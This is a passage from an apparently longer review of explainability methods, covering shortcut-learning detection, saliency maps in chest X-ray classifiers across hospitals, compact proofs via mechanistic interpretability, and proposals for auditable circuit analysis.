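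The maps may still have been partly accurate about the networks. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the test images had one, so the watermark probably affected their scores. But changing the test data identified the networks that had learned the shortcut, which the maps couldn't do. The performance of those networks fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs. However, an engineer must already suspect the watermark to build that test.

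The more promising methods look for patterns across many explanations. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) isolated the parts of sound clips that most influenced a classifier and had six audio-language models describe them. Another language model identified recurring sounds in the descriptions, and the researchers kept those on which at least three of the six models agreed. They had trained five classifiers on data with a misleading second sound, and four had learned to rely on it. The method named the sound for three of these four, such as laughter for a classifier meant to detect applause. For the fourth, whose misleading sound was wind, it reported only a "continuous sound". The fifth, a dog classifier, had not learned to rely on the sound of clocks, and the method did not report clocks for it.

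Five classifiers are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and the scoring was lenient about false alarms. For example, the applause classifier trained without laughter produced the concepts "beep" and "explosion". These didn't count against the method, but an engineer would have to investigate them.

Other methods work on images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps into tables, and reports finding cues that occur in few images and barely affect accuracy. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only the classifier's output probabilities, and found that a daisy classifier focused on the background vegetation. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted coloured blocks in a growing share of the training images. Its measure of reliance on real concepts fell as the networks became less accurate on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 and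 0.82 on two datasets. An engineer could tell from that drop that something was replacing the real concepts, but not what it was.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, used an established tool to detect misleading cues automatically by grouping similar attribution maps. It struggled when the features were complex or when very few images broke the misleading pattern, and those are the images that would expose the cue. Once a cue is known, explanations can help remove it, and correction methods that used them generally outperformed those that did not.

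Networks that are interpretable by design can also learn spurious cues. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to mark the concepts that seemed irrelevant so the network could stop using them. This depends on good judgement. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that unusual reasoning in a medical model may be clinically valid, so an expert often has to decide whether a concept is a mistake.

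### Explained, right and safe

An explanation of a prediction doesn't show that the prediction is right. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using two networks trained on one American hospital's chest X-rays to detect 12 conditions. The test covered 303,768 decisions per network, on images from that hospital, another American hospital and two in Vietnam. About half to two thirds of the conditions the networks flagged were not present.

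At the original hospital, a plausible explanation from the convolutional network did not indicate a correct prediction. Its maps' concentration on the chest separated correct flags from false ones no better than chance. Adding the maps to a detector based on the network's confidence improved its score by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

At the original hospital, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, after allowing for confidence, but in Vietnam they were more often right. A detector calibrated at the original hospital therefore performed worse in Vietnam with the maps than without them. Keeping only the more confident half of the Vietnamese flags cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50%.

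A system may be unsafe even if its explanations are true and its scores are good. At the second American hospital, the convolutional network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs well above most others. But the threshold from the original hospital was far too high there, and the share of these patients that the network flagged fell from 42% to 0.8%. Finding this failure required comparing the network's decisions with the diagnoses of many patients at the new hospital, because an explanation of one patient's score would not have revealed it.

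A proof doesn't close these gaps, since a verifier might prove that the pixels of a hospital tag are sufficient for the network's diagnosis. An engineer who recognized the tag could use that proof as conclusive evidence of a fault, but to anyone else it would look like any other proved reason. An output constraint can guarantee that a network never breaks a safety rule while explaining almost nothing about its predictions. Anyone who claims that a system is safe therefore has to specify the harm and the conditions of use, and give evidence, which may include an explanation, that the harm will not occur under those conditions.

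### Internal mechanisms as evidence

Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that are tried. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the algorithm a network's weights carry out, might let an auditor draw conclusions about the untested ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used such explanations to shorten proofs of how well a model performs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give most weight to the largest number and copy it.

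The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A compact proof uses the explanation to avoid most of this work and assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible. The verifier's proof that D and Q force a refusal is a tiny example, since the only fact it uses about the hidden unit is that its output is never negative.

This method is attractive for an audit because a wrong explanation weakens the guarantee without making it false, so the auditor doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method also grades explanations, since a more accurate one gives a tighter guarantee and a simpler one gives a proof that needs less computation.

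Using an explanation of a network can reduce the computation needed to prove its accuracy, but the proof then guarantees a lower accuracy. Running every input took about 140 trillion operations and established an average accuracy of 99.9%. A proof that treated the network's main parts separately took about 34 million and guaranteed 95.3%. One that relied more heavily on the explanation took about 2 million and guaranteed only 70.2%, though the networks were just as accurate. Gross and colleagues trace the loss to small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covers. These hardly matter in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine, and this worst-case error can grow quickly as it passes through the network.

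Researchers have since extended the method to networks that do modular addition and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing the proofs, which people had done by hand, as the main bottleneck for larger models. Software might write them instead, but the irregularities would remain.

Most mechanistic studies offer experiments instead of proofs. They identify a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly produces some behaviour, often by activation patching. The researcher runs the network on an altered input, gives one component the value it had on the original input, and measures how much of the original output returns. In the loan classifier, a blank file scores −5. Giving the hidden unit the value it had for the refused applicant raises this to −1, which suggests that the unit matters. But if the researcher switches the unit off for the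 applicant, her score falls by 4 points and the lender still refuses her. The unit therefore belongs in the circuit for her refusal if the researcher measures the score, but not if the researcher measures the decision.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper found both partly right, but their methods were too different for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines that an auditor could use to review a claim. The auditor would check that the study used new and altered inputs, reported failures, tried its method on random networks and intervened on components instead of relying on correlations. For a circuit, the auditor would also check that every component is necessary. Lan and colleagues warn that passing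 a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they have not yet tested the proposal in practice.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the principle that two auditors should reach the same conclusion, and considers circuits as evidence for the technical documentation that EU law requires of high-risk systems. The paper varies seven choices in the analysis, taking every option from a published implementation. The resulting claims were unstable, and standardising any one choice did not make them stable. A useful checklist would therefore have to settle several choices at once, or require researchers to report how much their conclusions change with those choices.

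Guarantees about mechanisms are not yet available for today's largest models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a mechanism found on one input persists for all nearby inputs. It works at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and reports a 40% end-to-end success rate over the full vocabulary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates the search for circuits with provable guarantees, but depends on verifiers that cannot handle the largest networks. An auditor who has the weights of such a network can still change its internal values and record the effects. The results support a claim about the inputs she tried, and she should report how she chose them.
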